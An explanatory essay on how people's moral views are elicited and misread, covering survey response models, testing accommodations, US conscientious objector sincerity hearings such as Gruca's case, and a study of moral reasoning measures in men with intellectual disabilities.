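# Accessible ways of asking people for their moral views

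## How people report a moral view, and where the report can fail

Psychologists ask people for their moral views to study moral judgement, governments ask in public consultations, tribunals ask to decide whether an objection to military service is sincere, and developers may ask to decide which values an AI system should follow. Most of them ask in writing or in a formal interview. Both methods require skills that have little to do with morality, such as reading, keeping a long question in mind and finding words in front of a stranger. People who read little, answer in a second language, or think and speak in unusual ways can hold a firm moral view and still fail to get it across.

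Listeners can easily misread a failure of this kind. They may think that a muddled answer reflects a muddled view, that a stock phrase reflects a borrowed one, or that a long pause means the person is making something up. A listener who discounts the answer for such a reason has mistaken a lack of articulacy (skill at expressing a view and its reasons in a way listeners find orderly and convincing) for the lack of a sincere moral view (one the person actually holds, not one stated for advantage, to please, or as a guess).

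The usual remedy is to change the elicitation format, which is the way a question is asked and answered. An interviewer can read the question aloud, allow more time, add pictures, offer two scenarios to choose between, bring in a translator or a helper, or let a group discuss it. Such a change is an accommodation if it removes an obstacle for the respondent without altering the question. However, a format that makes answering easier may also push people towards a different answer, or let a helper decide the answer for them. Most of the research on this concerns school tests, health preferences and reports of well-being, so it applies to moral views only by analogy.

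### Four steps from question to answer

The best-known account of how people get from a question to an answer comes from survey research. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide the process into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and reporting. They describe an attitude as a network of beliefs in long-term memory, in which "beliefs" include memories of particular events, images and feelings as well as general propositions. This broad definition matters here because many people hold their moral views as memories of particular episodes and have never turned them into a principle.

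Marta, an invented respondent, left school at twelve and reads slowly. Years ago she promised to fetch a friend from hospital and did not go. The friend had arranged nothing else and waited two hours in the cold. Marta has thought ever since that a promise to a friend matters a great deal, because the friend stops looking for other help. Now someone hands her a form with the question "How important is it to keep a promise made to a friend, where this is possible, and why?"

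People can misunderstand a question as soon as they read it. Marta stumbles over "where this is possible" and thinks the question is whether people manage to keep their promises. Most people she knows do not, so she honestly ticks "not important". Neighbouring questions can mislead her too. Tourangeau and Rasinski ran an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure piece of American legislation. When the question about the bill came immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured it, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. People seem to have guessed from the context what the bill was for. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, clearer wording removed the effect.

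Even if Marta understands the question, she won't recall everything relevant to it. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat retrieval as a kind of sampling that over-represents whatever is easiest to recall. That depends on things like how recently she last thought of it, which need not match how much it matters to her. Last week her brother-in-law promised to mend her door and forgot. She hardly minded, but on a timed form she would think of that rather than the hospital, which was years ago and would come to mind if she had ten minutes.

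Judgement means turning what has come to mind into one verdict. If Marta remembers the hospital and also remembers breaking a promise of secrecy because a friend was in danger, she has to place each memory on a scale of importance, decide how much each one counts, and merge them. But she has two firm views about two sorts of promise and no average of the two. The standard of comparison can move as well. If the previous item was about saving a life, a promise may look small beside it. Something like this may lie behind a finding on a real moral question that Tourangeau and Rasinski take from earlier survey work. Fewer people said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when a question about a serious birth defect came first. (The finding alone does not settle at which step the first question does its work.)

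Marta then has to report her judgement, which means fitting it to the boxes on offer and editing it to seem consistent or respectable. Her thought is "you just don't do that to someone", and none of the boxes matches it. She is ashamed of her spelling and wants to be done, so in the space for reasons she writes "because its right", and whoever reads the form sees a stock phrase. This last step is hard in a production measure, a test in which respondents give moral reasons in their own words. A recognition measure, in which they pick or rate reasons written by someone else, moves much of the difficulty back to reading and comprehension.

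In *Why ask them?*, a thesis on questionnaires for people with intellectual disabilities, Kooijmans (2025) applies the same model to respondents who find every step harder, and lists the patterns this difficulty produces in their answers. Two of these can be mistaken for opinions. One is acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, which is most common when people do not know the answer. The other is picking the last option in a list because the earlier ones are no longer in working memory.

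Tourangeau, who originated the model, acknowledges in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) that it neglects motivational and social sources of error, and he looks to other approaches to account for them. Marta may understand, remember and judge well and still give the interviewer the answer she thinks an educated person would like.

A harder problem is that a person may have no existing view to report. Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that people who know and care little about an issue can construct an answer on the spot from cues in the situation, so a change of format can change the answer. This is probably not a problem for questions about promise-keeping, because nearly everyone has broken a promise or suffered from a broken one. It is more likely with an unfamiliar dilemma about a runaway tram. Unstable answers alone don't show that a person has no view, since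 someone with a stable attitude can still answer inconsistently if they recall something different each time.

### Which difficulties are irrelevant

Most of Marta's trouble came from irrelevant difficulty, which is anything that makes a question hard to answer but isn't part of what the question is meant to find out. Specialists in educational testing call this construct-irrelevant variance. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, explains it more plainly by separating the target skills an exam exists to measure from the access skills a person needs to take it. On a statistics exam, calculating a margin of error is a target skill, while filling in small circles neatly with a pencil is an access skill. An accommodation should make up for missing access skills but not for missing target skills. Kooijmans uses a related idea for questionnaires, cognitive accessibility,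 which is the degree to which a question avoids demands on memory, reading and abstraction that it doesn't need to test.

For moral questions, it is harder to separate the target from the access skills, and the division depends on the asker's purpose. Reading is nearly always an access skill. Weighing two conflicting promises seems to be part of the target. Giving reasons could be either. Someone studying moral reasoning needs the reasons, but someone who only wants to know what people think of promises could do without them, and would be wrong to mark Marta down for "because its right".

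*Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) summarises how the American professional standards for testing classify changes to a test. An accommodation keeps scores comparable, while a modification leaves the test measuring only part of what it should. The same change can be either, depending on what the test is meant to measure. NAGB, the board that sets policy for the US national school assessment, has published conclusions from a research review on reading tests. Extra time may be acceptable if reading speed is not part of what the test measures. Reading the test aloud probably changes what it measures, and the review advises against pooling those scores with ordinary ones.

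In Marta's case, reading the question aloud is an accommodation on any sensible view of the question's purpose, while dropping "and why" is a modification. A third kind of change is to ask, "Your friend is waiting at the hospital and you promised to fetch her; is it all right to stay at home?" This is probably a different question, because it concerns one promise with high stakes and already contains half of Marta's own reason. Lovett thinks the distinction between accommodation and modification is sound in theory but often unclear in practice, because nobody has checked whether the scores stay comparable.

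A researcher would have to check measurement equivalence, which means that the same answer has the same meaning in two formats, languages or groups. If people say "very important" more readily to a friendly interviewer than they tick it on paper, a spoken "very important" indicates less importance than a ticked one, and a researcher who adds the two together is adding different quantities. The paper form isn't neutral either. If Marta misreads a question that a lawyer understands, the same tick on the same form means different things. The testing standards recognize that departing from the standard procedure for some people can make scores more comparable.

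### The interaction hypothesis

Educational testing has an empirical check on whether an accommodation is fair. If a change removes an obstacle, it should help only the people who face that obstacle. If everyone gains equally, the change may have made the test easier. Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, call this the interaction hypothesis because it predicts a statistical interaction between the type of student and the testing condition. To test it, researchers give both groups the exam with and without the accommodation and subtract one group's gain from the other's.

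Here are four made-up outcomes for a mathematics exam, marked out of 100, which some pupils read for themselves and others hear read aloud.

| Outcome | Poor readers | Good readers | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only poor readers gain | 40 to 60 | 70 to 70 | 20 |
| Both gain, poor readers more | 40 to 60 | 70 to 76 | 14 |
| Both gain equally | 40 to 50 | 70 to 80 | 0 |
| Good readers do worse | 40 to 41 | 70 to 61 | 10 |

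The first row is the strict form of the hypothesis, which has not held up well. Sireci and colleagues found 38 studies with usable data on pupils with disabilities or limited English. In most of the studies that bore on the hypothesis, all groups gained, and the pupils who faced the obstacle generally gained more. They therefore proposed the second row as the standard. They also argued that when everyone gains, the ordinary conditions may be too strict for everyone, in which case they should be relaxed for all. The result in the fourth row looks like a success if one considers only the gap between groups. It occurred in one study of simplified English that they reviewed, where the gap narrowed because fluent speakers did worse.

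Later reviews are mixed. Tindal reports a 2012 meta-analysis by Gregg and Nelson in which extra time raised the scores of students with learning disabilities by 0.90 standard deviations and those of other students by 0.66. In 2014, Buzick and Stone found that reading tests aloud to students with disabilities raised their scores by 0.56 in reading but only 0.13 in mathematics. Other students gained 0.08 in mathematics, which is too close to 0.13 to count as a differential benefit. So reading aloud helped most on the tests where it probably changes what is measured. The interaction test cannot detect this problem, because doing part of a task for people also gives the most help to those who are worst at it.

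The check also doesn't show why a format worked. Sireci and colleagues describe an experiment with 181 pupils who had learning disabilities and 184 who did not. Extra time and large print helped both groups about equally. Reading the passage out loud helped only the pupils with learning disabilities, but it was also the only condition in which each child sat alone with an adult, which may explain part of the gain. Comparing a spoken interview with a written form raises the same problem. New evidence is arriving slowly. In NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, an annual review from a research centre in Minnesota, only 6 of the 13 studies from 2024 compared effects on scores.

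All of this relies on there being correct answers, because a gain is a rise in marks. The question about promises has no marks, so if Marta ticks "important" on paper and says "very important" aloud, we can't tell from the two answers which is better. Scores on a school test can also suggest that an accommodation has gone too far. In Kentucky, pupils with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations sometimes outscored their non-disabled classmates, which Sireci and colleagues thought unlikely to reflect what the pupils knew. No distribution of views about promises would look implausible in that way.

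Researchers who study subjective answers have looked for indirect ways to check them. Kooijmans and colleagues reworded a questionnaire on everyday skills for adults with mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning, and took it as a good sign that the adults' ratings moved closer to their carers'. This check works for skills a carer can observe, such as cleaning a bathroom, but on a moral question, agreement might only mean that the carer had influenced the person's answer.

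Another substitute is to test for consistency. Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 75 health studies connected with choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between described options and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counts. Some of these surveys repeat a choice to see whether the answer stays the same, or include an option that is worse in every respect. Pearce and colleagues found little agreement on how to make sure respondents understand. They also list refusing to trade one feature for any amount of another as a possible result of difficulty. In a moral survey, that refusal may instead be sincere, because someone who would never break a promise for any gain will answer the same way. If researchers drop the respondents who fail such checks, they change whose views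 the results represent.

Part of the interaction test still applies. People who never faced the obstacle should give much the same moral answers in both formats. If fluent readers also become stricter about promises when an interviewer reads the question aloud, the interviewer is affecting their answers in some way other than by helping them read it.

### Three questions for every case

Without correct answers to count, the evidence on any format has to come from three narrower questions.

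1. Does the format raise the share of people who can answer? The effect can be large. Kooijmans cites a study of loneliness (not of moral views) in which 83% of respondents with mild to moderate intellectual disability answered a more accessible measure, against 25% for the less accessible one. A completed form is weak evidence of a view, however, since a person can complete one by choosing the last option every time.

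2. Does it make answers more stable? The usual measure is test-retest reliability, or how closely a person's results agree when the same test is given twice, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Someone who says yes to everything will score perfectly, so stability counts for more when the researcher has also put some of the questions the other way round.

3. Does it shift the content of the answers? Yes-or-no questions show why this needs asking separately. According to Kooijmans, more people with intellectual disabilities understand them than any other kind, and they may also encourage people to say yes. A shift is not always a distortion, either. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that context can lead a person to apply a norm whose relevance she had not seen before, and that the change may last. The hardest cases are the people whom the accommodation exists for, because those who could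 not answer in the old format have left no earlier answer to compare with the new one.

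## Judging sincerity at conscientious objector hearings

For much of the twentieth century, American draft boards had to judge whether young men sincerely objected to killing. The boards had no correct answers to check against, and applicants, unlike most people who fill in a survey, could gain a great deal by lying. Federal law exempted from combat anyone who "by reason of religious training and belief" was conscientiously opposed to "participation in war in any form". An applicant had to convince his board that he objected to every war, that his objection was religious (which the courts eventually read to include moral and ethical conviction), and that he was sincere.

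A man recognized as a conscientious objector to the US draft did unarmed service, or two years of civilian work if he objected to any part in the military. If his claim was rejected and he still refused to serve, he risked five years in prison. The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, but the procedure left an unusually full record of officials trying to judge whether someone sincerely held a moral view. *Problems of Proof in Conscientious Objector Cases* (Field, 1972) examines the procedure step by step and concludes that its results were unreliable.

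### One applicant's form and interview

Stanley Gruca was a nineteen-year-old high school graduate working as a pipefitter when his troubles with his Ohio draft board began. He later sued the Army, and the federal appeals court in Washington quoted his answers in its decision, *Stanley Lawrence Gruca, Appellant, v. Secretary of the Army* (1970).

Gruca began by filling in Form 150, the questionnaire for conscientious objectors. It was a difficult production measure that required applicants to describe their belief in writing, explain where they got it, and show how they had acted on it. Gruca wrote that the Supreme Being had said "all people was to be created equal" and that we should love our neighbours. He said his parents and a neighbour had taught him that it was wrong to kill and fight, but that he would use force to stop a fight if two people were attacking one. As an example of acting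 on his belief, he wrote that when the men at work argued with him about little things, he told them they could argue all they wanted.

None of this reads like a case against war, but Gruca made a serious argument elsewhere in his file. He pointed out that if he killed someone in a place "where it is called war" it was all right, but if he killed someone on the road "they call me a murderer". He was asking why a name should change what a killing is, and with the grammar corrected, his argument would earn credit in a philosophy seminar.

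The board then called Gruca in. According to Field, these interviews typically lasted about ten minutes, behind closed doors and without a lawyer. The board members were volunteers who worked one or two evenings a month and often lacked the time to study a file properly. The secretary's notes record that Gruca had felt this way for a year or a year and a half, and that his mother had told him all violence was wrong, "against any living thing". He liked to fish, occasionally hunted, and would use force to protect himself. When the members asked whether he would do civilian work instead of military service, he "guessed" so but did not know. They noted that he was very quiet and "either could not or would not express himself in any way", and they refused the exemption.

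Gruca's silence may be strong evidence about his sincerity if he was unwilling to express himself, but it is no evidence if he was unable to. The board did not decide which was true, and this counted against him because the law put the burden of proof on the applicant.

An applicant who wrote badly still had to rely on writing, even though he was interviewed in person. A court reviewing the case could look only at his file, and under the 1972 rules that Field describes, an applicant who gave the board new information aloud had to summarise it in writing himself. The same rules entitled anyone who did not speak English adequately to an interpreter, but that was not Gruca's difficulty. The judges' only record of his interview was the secretary's notes.

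### Why boards distrusted good answers too

The boards had a real problem, even if it is easy to side with Gruca. Field thought that a man who took competent advice early enough could assemble a file with nothing suspicious in it, whether or not he objected to war. If he succeeded, someone else was sent in his place. A board that believed every well-made file would be rewarding good advice, which would not help someone like Gruca either.

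Demeanour seemed to offer better evidence of sincerity than letters, since an applicant has less control over how he comes across in person than over what he writes. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court gave this idea some support. The justices called an objector's sincerity "purely a subjective question" and held that any fact casting doubt on his truthfulness was relevant. They found no record that Witmer had seemed "shifty or evasive", and only then turned to the facts in his file. Field took this and several lower-court decisions to suggest that a board could reject a man for his demeanour alone if it recorded its impression.

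Field had little confidence in such impressions. A man may look evasive because he is nervous, and ten minutes is too short to tell the difference. She thought inarticulate or poorly educated applicants might suffer most, and she cited a case study in which details such as dress and posture became important to the decision. Her argument about education rests on how the hearings worked. The approval patterns she reports compare applicants by church membership, not schooling. Approval rates by schooling would be hard to interpret anyway because, as she suggested, better-off men may have been more likely to hold the less traditional kinds of objection.

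Applicants can also rehearse their manner, just as they can prepare a letter. A confident speaker with a good adviser can do this more easily than a shy pipefitter, so judging by demeanour may miss the insincere applicants it is supposed to catch.

Witmer lost because he had contradicted himself. He was a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory, and he first asked for exemption both as a farmer and as a conscientious objector. In the farming request he promised to "contribute a satisfactory amount for the war effort", though nobody had worked the land for 23 years, apart from a garden plot. He also stated that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him, but claimed to be a minister after the board turned him down. Later he refused even unarmed service, arguing that the boy who makes the snowballs is as much to blame as the one who throws them. The justices found that this record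 justified doubting his sincerity.

A contradiction like this is better evidence of insincerity than a shifty look, because an outsider can check it and the applicant can try to explain it. The case also shows that a vivid phrase didn't guarantee success, since the justices quoted his remark about snowballs against him. But contradictions can have innocent causes. Someone who misreads questions or copies official-sounding phrases will contradict himself more often than someone who reads easily, so a board that counts contradictions without asking about them is partly measuring how well people fill in forms.

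### Beliefs in the applicant's own terms

Ten years after Witmer, in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court removed an obstacle unrelated to sincerity. The law defined religious belief as belief in relation to a "Supreme Being". Seeger had declined to say yes or no when asked whether he believed in one, and had professed a religious faith in "a purely ethical creed". The justices held that a belief qualified if it was sincere and filled the same place in a person's life as an orthodox believer's belief in God. Boards had to decide whether an objector's beliefs were sincere and whether they were religious "in his own scheme of things". They could not dismiss a belief as "incomprehensible", and they had to expect people to express their beliefs "in a multitude of ways". Forest Peter, whose case the justices decided at the same time, had conceded that one could call his belief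 a belief in God, but added, "These just do not happen to be the words I use."

In effect, the decision treated religious vocabulary as an irrelevant difficulty. But the men who benefited were well able to express their views in other words. Seeger cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza, and Peter quoted a clergyman's definition of religion. The new test was also demanding. Field doubted that even an honest applicant could always tell whether his objection to war held the same place in his life as God held in someone else's.

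The justices left the board to decide in every case, as a question of fact, whether the objector was sincere. So after 1965 Gruca could describe his belief however he liked, but he still lost because the board did not think he meant it.

### What a court could put right

The D.C. Circuit judges who heard Gruca's appeal were uneasy about it. They compared his wording with letters from Seeger and from Welsh, another objector who had won in the Supreme Court. Seeger had written about "the welfare of humanity" and "the preservation of the democratic values". However sincere the two men were, the judges thought their fluency gave them a significant advantage, and that the exemption was in danger of becoming a shelter for "the glib or well educated". The judges wrote that they could not "pretend that justice has been done" if the board had mistaken inability for unwillingness.

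The judges still upheld the refusal. A court could overturn a board only if its decision had no "basis in fact", and almost any unfavourable evidence would provide one. The judges said that some facts supported the board without depending on Gruca's ability to express himself, but they did not say which. Of the reasons they had discussed, his demeanour and the difficulty of getting information out of him clearly did depend on it. Another reason was that he "had never given much thought to the subject", but that may mean only that he had not thought about it before he talked to his mother. He had also told the board in a letter that he did not apply at eighteen because he "was thinking about this".

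The remaining evidence is that his view was recent and came from a conversation with his mother. The timing at least doesn't depend on how articulate he was, but it is weak evidence, because most of a nineteen-year-old's views about war are fairly recent. The source is weak evidence too, since many people get their morals from their mothers.

The judges took some comfort in thinking that a board from Gruca's own area should be used to the way he spoke. Field gives reasons to doubt this. In a 1966 study, about 70% of board members had white-collar jobs, and she thought members no longer knew the men they were drafting, if they ever had.

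Gruca may have suffered what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she uses the term for cases where a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The board members did Gruca this kind of injustice if they took his grammar as a sign of dishonesty because of what they assumed about young working men. An innocent misjudgment of a quiet stranger wouldn't count on Fricker's account. It is unclear from the record which happened. The distinction affects the remedy, because a prejudiced listener needs to correct his own assumptions, while an unprejudiced one may only need more time and better evidence.

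A board that has to give its reasons is easier to correct. The D.C. Circuit was "disturbed" that Gruca's board had not explained its decision in any detail, but excused it because lay volunteers could not be expected to work with the precision of a court. Gruca's own failure to explain himself still counted as part of the evidence against him.

Eight months later, in *Clay v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with another unexplained refusal, this time of the boxer better known as Muhammad Ali. The Justice Department had advised his appeal board that he failed all three tests, and the board turned him down. By the time the case reached the Court, the government had conceded that his beliefs were religious and no longer disputed his sincerity. The justices reversed his conviction because nobody could tell whether the board had relied on the third ground or on one of the two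 the government had abandoned. They also held that the Department had been wrong to tell the board to disregard a finding of sincerity merely because Clay had applied late.

*Clay* did not require every board to give reasons, but a few months later Congress entitled rejected applicants to a brief written statement of reasons on request. Field explains that without reasons, a court could uphold a refusal on a ground that the board had considered and rejected. She argued that a board relying on demeanour should at least have to describe what it saw, because a court cannot assess the word "shifty" on its own. A rule like that would have helped Gruca, because his board would have had to decide between "could not" and "would not" and say what had convinced it.

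### Whether conduct and witnesses are fairer

If eloquence is a poor guide to sincerity, the obvious alternative is to look at how a person has lived and ask the people who know him. Some people can judge an act right or wrong without being able to explain why, and their conduct may be the best evidence they have.

The draft system investigated objectors more thoroughly before 1967. When an appeal board was inclined to refuse an objector, the FBI interviewed people who knew him, and then a hearing officer met him. He could bring a lawyer and witnesses to the hearing. Field reports an estimate that the Justice Department recommended exemption in more than 70% of these cases. Many local boards routinely refused all but the clearest claims in order to get the investigation done, so the figure doesn't mean that they had misjudged 70% of the men. But it does suggest that many claims looked better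 after an investigation. A study by the law professor Ralph Reisner found that, in this period, a man's own statements or demeanour rarely decided whether officials thought him sincere. When they rejected a man as insincere, the most common reason was that he could not explain contrary evidence the FBI had found.

Such an inquiry could gather a lot of evidence. In Clay's case, the FBI interviewed some 35 people, and the hearing officer, a retired judge, heard Clay, his parents, one of his lawyers and a minister before concluding that he was sincere. The hearing officer in Witmer's case had also recommended exemption. The Department overruled both officers, even though they had met the applicants. A longer meeting didn't always help the objector, though. The officer who dealt with Arno Jakobson, whose case the justices decided along with Seeger's, thought he was insincere. Congress abolished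 the procedure in 1967, partly because the Department could not keep up with the appeals, and Gruca applied too late to benefit from the procedure.

After that, applicants mostly had to supply the evidence themselves. Gruca had two letters. His mother wrote that he had always been against fighting and never liked to see anything die, whether "a person an animal or a bird". A neighbour wrote that she had talked to him several times and that he wanted no part in violence. These are useful statements from people who knew him, and his mother's suggests that he was averse to violence long before he formed the opinion he gave the board, although a hostile reader could say that her "always" contradicts his "about a year". The D.C. Circuit mentioned the letters mainly because their writers had the same difficulty with words as he did.

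Asking other people doesn't remove the advantage of education, because witnesses tend to come from the applicant's own circle and write about as well as he does. Even excellent witnesses did not guarantee an exemption. Field discusses an applicant named O'Brien, who had letters from friends, his brothers, his roommate, professors and a minister. According to his unofficial transcript, the board told him it believed he was sincere. It still refused him and advised him to appeal. Witnesses can also be mistaken or dishonest, and a helper who drafts a letter may put his own views into it.

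Conduct raises similar problems. Field points out that a man can join a church or a campaign to strengthen his claim, and that someone with strong convictions may never have done anything that shows them. In the studies she cites, boards were most likely to believe members of pacifist churches, then members of other churches, and then men with no church. Reisner found that length of membership and regularity of attendance seemed to make little difference. If so, boards were relying on church affiliation while ignoring the behaviour that would have made it evidence of sincerity. A file that showed opposition to the Vietnam War reduced a man's chances, presumably because it made him seem to object to that war alone.

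An objector can be sincere without having courage, legal knowledge or good grammar. In Gruca's case, the government argued that a sincere objector would never let the Army induct him, as Gruca had done. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. The judges observed that it takes a great deal of nerve to refuse the oath while everyone around you is taking it, and they did not think a nineteen-year-old should have to risk prison to be believed.

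On this evidence, judging an applicant by his conduct is fairer than judging him by his eloquence when someone else looks for examples on his behalf and finding none does not count against him. It is much less fair when he has to produce the examples himself. A man who moves from job to job, belongs to no church and keeps his opinions to himself will have almost nothing to show, and in *Witmer* the justices counted the lack of any earlier expression of belief as a further sign of insincerity.

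Sincerity is hard to judge partly because applicants have so much to gain from an exemption. Field raised the possibility of making the exemption less attractive, so that fewer people would lie to get it and boards could more easily believe those who applied. Respondents to an ordinary survey gain almost nothing by giving a particular answer, and a researcher who hears a halting answer about promises can allow more time and ask again.

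## Spoken interview or multiple choice: moral reasoning in men with intellectual disabilities

Stanley Gruca's draft board wanted him to give reasons in his own words, and finding words was his weakest skill. The board could instead have written out several reasons for refusing to fight and let him point to the one he agreed with. Replacing a production measure with a recognition measure in this way seems an obvious way to help anyone who struggles to explain himself.

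Langdon, Clare and Murphy (2010), in *Developing an understanding of the literature relating to the moral development*, reviewed twenty studies of moral reasoning in people with intellectual disabilities and found them hard to trust. Most used tests of unknown reliability, and none took account of language ability, so low scores could have reflected difficulty talking rather than poor moral reasoning. The reviewers suggested that people with communication difficulties might find it easier to choose a reason than to produce one.

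The same psychologists and a fourth colleague then tried both methods on the same people in *The psychometric properties of the Socio-Moral Reflection Measure* (Langdon, Murphy and colleagues, 2010). They recruited 32 men with intellectual disabilities, whose average IQ was 59, from support services in the east of England, and 28 men without intellectual disabilities, whose average IQ was 102. Each man completed an IQ test, a test of spoken language, some questionnaires and two tests of moral reasoning, then repeated the moral reasoning tests two weeks later. The psychologists predicted that the recognition measure would work better for the men with disabilities, but it worked much worse.

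### The two tests

The Socio-Moral Reflection Measure is a production measure with eleven short questions about promises, truth, helping family and friends, saving lives, stealing, obeying the law and sending lawbreakers to prison. Respondents say whether something is very important, important or not important, and then explain why. The test takes about twenty minutes, and people can answer it in writing or aloud. An interviewer asked the men with disabilities the questions and wrote down their answers word for word.

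One question is similar to the one Marta could not answer on her written form. It begins with "Think about when you've made a promise to a friend of yours" and then asks how important it is for people to keep such promises if they can. This opening would probably have helped her, because it asks the person to recall a real promise before making a general judgement.

The Moral Theme Inventory is a recognition measure that American researchers developed mainly for children. The respondent listens to a recorded story with a moral message. In one of them, a boy is looking after his baby sister when his friends invite him to play football. Langdon and colleagues used two of the four original stories and replaced the American vocabulary and place names with British ones. After each story, the respondent has five tasks:

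1. He answers ten true-or-false questions about what happened.
2. He hears four shorter stories and rates how closely the message of each matches that of the main story. Only one has the same message, while the others share its characters, actions or setting.
3. He chooses the short story that matches best.
4. He rates a list of moral messages for how well they fit the main story.
5. He picks the two messages that fit best.

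These tasks have right answers, and a respondent gains points for rating the correct messages highly and loses points for rating the wrong ones highly. So the inventory mostly tests whether he can work out what the story is meant to teach, which he could do perfectly while disagreeing with it. Most recognition measures instead ask people to choose the reason closest to their own. If the inventory failed, that wouldn't show that choosing from a list is a bad way to express a view.

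### Why the easier format did worse

The table gives the test-retest reliability of each measure over the two weeks.

| | Men with intellectual disabilities | Comparison men | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken interview | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Recorded stories | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The interview was almost as reliable for the men with disabilities as for the comparison men. With the recorded stories, a disabled man's score on one occasion only weakly predicted his score on the next.

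A researcher who looked only at the 0.81 in the last column could easily have missed this and concluded that the inventory was fit for everyone. The coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes between the two occasions. When two groups with very different averages are combined, the gap between them counts as a lasting difference and raises the coefficient.

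The 0.20 also needs some caution. The men with disabilities scored closer together than the comparison men, which lowers the coefficient by itself. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if their scores had been as stable as the comparison men's, the coefficient would have been about 0.48. The further drop to 0.20 reflects less stable answers. With fewer than thirty men in the group, the usual margin of error is also wide, running from about −0.2 to 0.5 for the 0.20 and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for the 0.74. The interview was very probably more reliable, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

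Langdon and colleagues think the inventory overloaded the men's working memory. A respondent has to remember the main story while he listens to four others, compares each with it, and then judges a list of messages against it. In the interview, he has to remember only one short question. During the sessions the men seemed to struggle to understand the tasks, and the psychologists suspected some were guessing.

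Their scores fit this suspicion fairly well. The men with disabilities answered an average of 14.5 of the 20 true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 19 for the comparison men and 10 expected from guessing. Twice, they also had to pick the matching short story out of four. Of 28 men, 6 were right both times, 10 were right once and 12 were wrong both times. If all of them had guessed, the expected numbers would be about 2, 10 and 16. So some men could do the task, but many others did no better than chance.

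The memory explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly by comparing the men's memory scores with their inventory results or by trying an easier version of the inventory. Language may also have been part of the problem. Among the men with disabilities, inventory scores rose with spoken language ability (a correlation of 0.40) but had no clear relationship to IQ. The psychologists still thought a simpler recognition measure could be useful.

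The men's ratings within a single session were consistent with one another, even though their total scores changed a lot two weeks later. Acquiescence or another habit of answering could explain the consistency.

The interview was more accessible. Every man with a disability gave scorable answers to at least seven of the eleven questions, the minimum for a reliable score, so the psychologists did not have to discard anyone's interview. Some men had trouble with the question of whether it is important for a person to live even if he doesn't want to, and the interviewer had to repeat some questions to get scorable answers.

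Repeating a question may lead people to change their answer, since a man who hears "why?" again may conclude that his first reason was wrong. On two questionnaires about self-presentation, the men with disabilities were much more inclined than the comparison men to describe themselves favourably. But among the men with disabilities, those who did this most did not score reliably higher or lower in the interview. This is mildly reassuring about the interview scores, although a small study could easily miss such an effect.

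"Every man" also excludes those who had left the study. Four of the 32 men with disabilities withdrew, and the researcher withdrew a fifth man who seemed too anxious. One of the four withdrew by telephone message, one preferred the activities at his day centre, and two asked to stop after the assessment had begun. None of the comparison men withdrew. The interview may not have caused the withdrawals, because it was part of a long series of tests.

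### What happens to the answers

After a man answers, a trained rater assigns each of his reasons to a stage. The stages come from psychologist John Gibbs's revision of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Here are invented reasons for keeping a promise, one for each stage.

| Stage | Basis of the reason | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority, rules and punishment | "You have to, or you get told off." |
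| 2 | Exchange and advantage | "Then he'll keep his promises to you." |
| 3 | Feelings, care and good conduct | "She'd be hurt if you let her down." |
| 4 | Rights, responsibility and conscience | "People couldn't rely on anyone's word." |

All four speakers might think that keeping promises is very important, but the rater scores the kind of reason each one gives. The rater then averages the stages across the questions and multiplies by 100, so totals run from 100 to 400. A man who gives six Stage 2 reasons, one Stage 1 reason and one Stage 3 reason gets 200.

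The men with disabilities averaged 200, which is Stage 2, and the comparison men averaged 338, a little above Stage 3. Stage 2 is typical of British schoolchildren aged about ten, according to the norms in *Is It Still Double Edged?*, a study of video games and students' moral reasoning. The men with disabilities in the 2010 study had an average age of 46. In their review, Langdon and colleagues had objected to treating adults with intellectual disabilities as similar to children of the same "mental age", but ranking the men by stage can lead readers to much the same comparison.

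The scoring also brings back some of the difficulty that the spoken format removed. Marta thinks a broken promise is bad because the friend has stopped looking for other help. If she says all of that, a rater would probably put her answer at Stage 3, as concern for another person. If she says only "you have to", the rater might put the same view at Stage 1. Two raters would probably agree about each answer, as they did in a sample of the men's interviews (0.98), but they can score only what she says.

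### Adjusting for language and IQ

Langdon and colleagues wanted to know how much of the gap between the groups came from language ability or general intelligence. They estimated how large the gap would be if all the men had the same language score, and then if they all had the same IQ. The table shows the range of plausible gaps (the 95% confidence interval), measured as how many points higher the comparison men scored. Where the range includes zero, there may be no gap.

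| Score | No adjustment | Same language ability | Same IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, total | 106 to 136 | 64 to 125 | 9 to 93 |
| Interview, promises | 85 to 130 | 41 to 114 | −17 to 126 |
| Interview, obeying the law | 168 to 228 | 127 to 248 | 92 to 253 |
| Recorded stories, total | 18 to 29 | 4 to 24 | −15 to 13 |

A clear gap remained after the adjustment for language, but it may still reflect the men's difficulty in expressing their reasoning. The language test asked them to give the opposites of words, put words into the right form at the end of a sentence, and complete analogies. Someone could do all that and still be unable to tell a stranger why stealing is wrong, in which case the adjustment corrects for too little. It may also correct for too much, since completing an analogy takes reasoning as well as language.

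Adjusting for IQ narrowed the differences more. The overall gap in the interview became only just significant, and obeying the law was the only one of the seven topics that still showed a significant difference. Langdon and colleagues concluded that general intellectual functioning could account for many of the differences between the groups.

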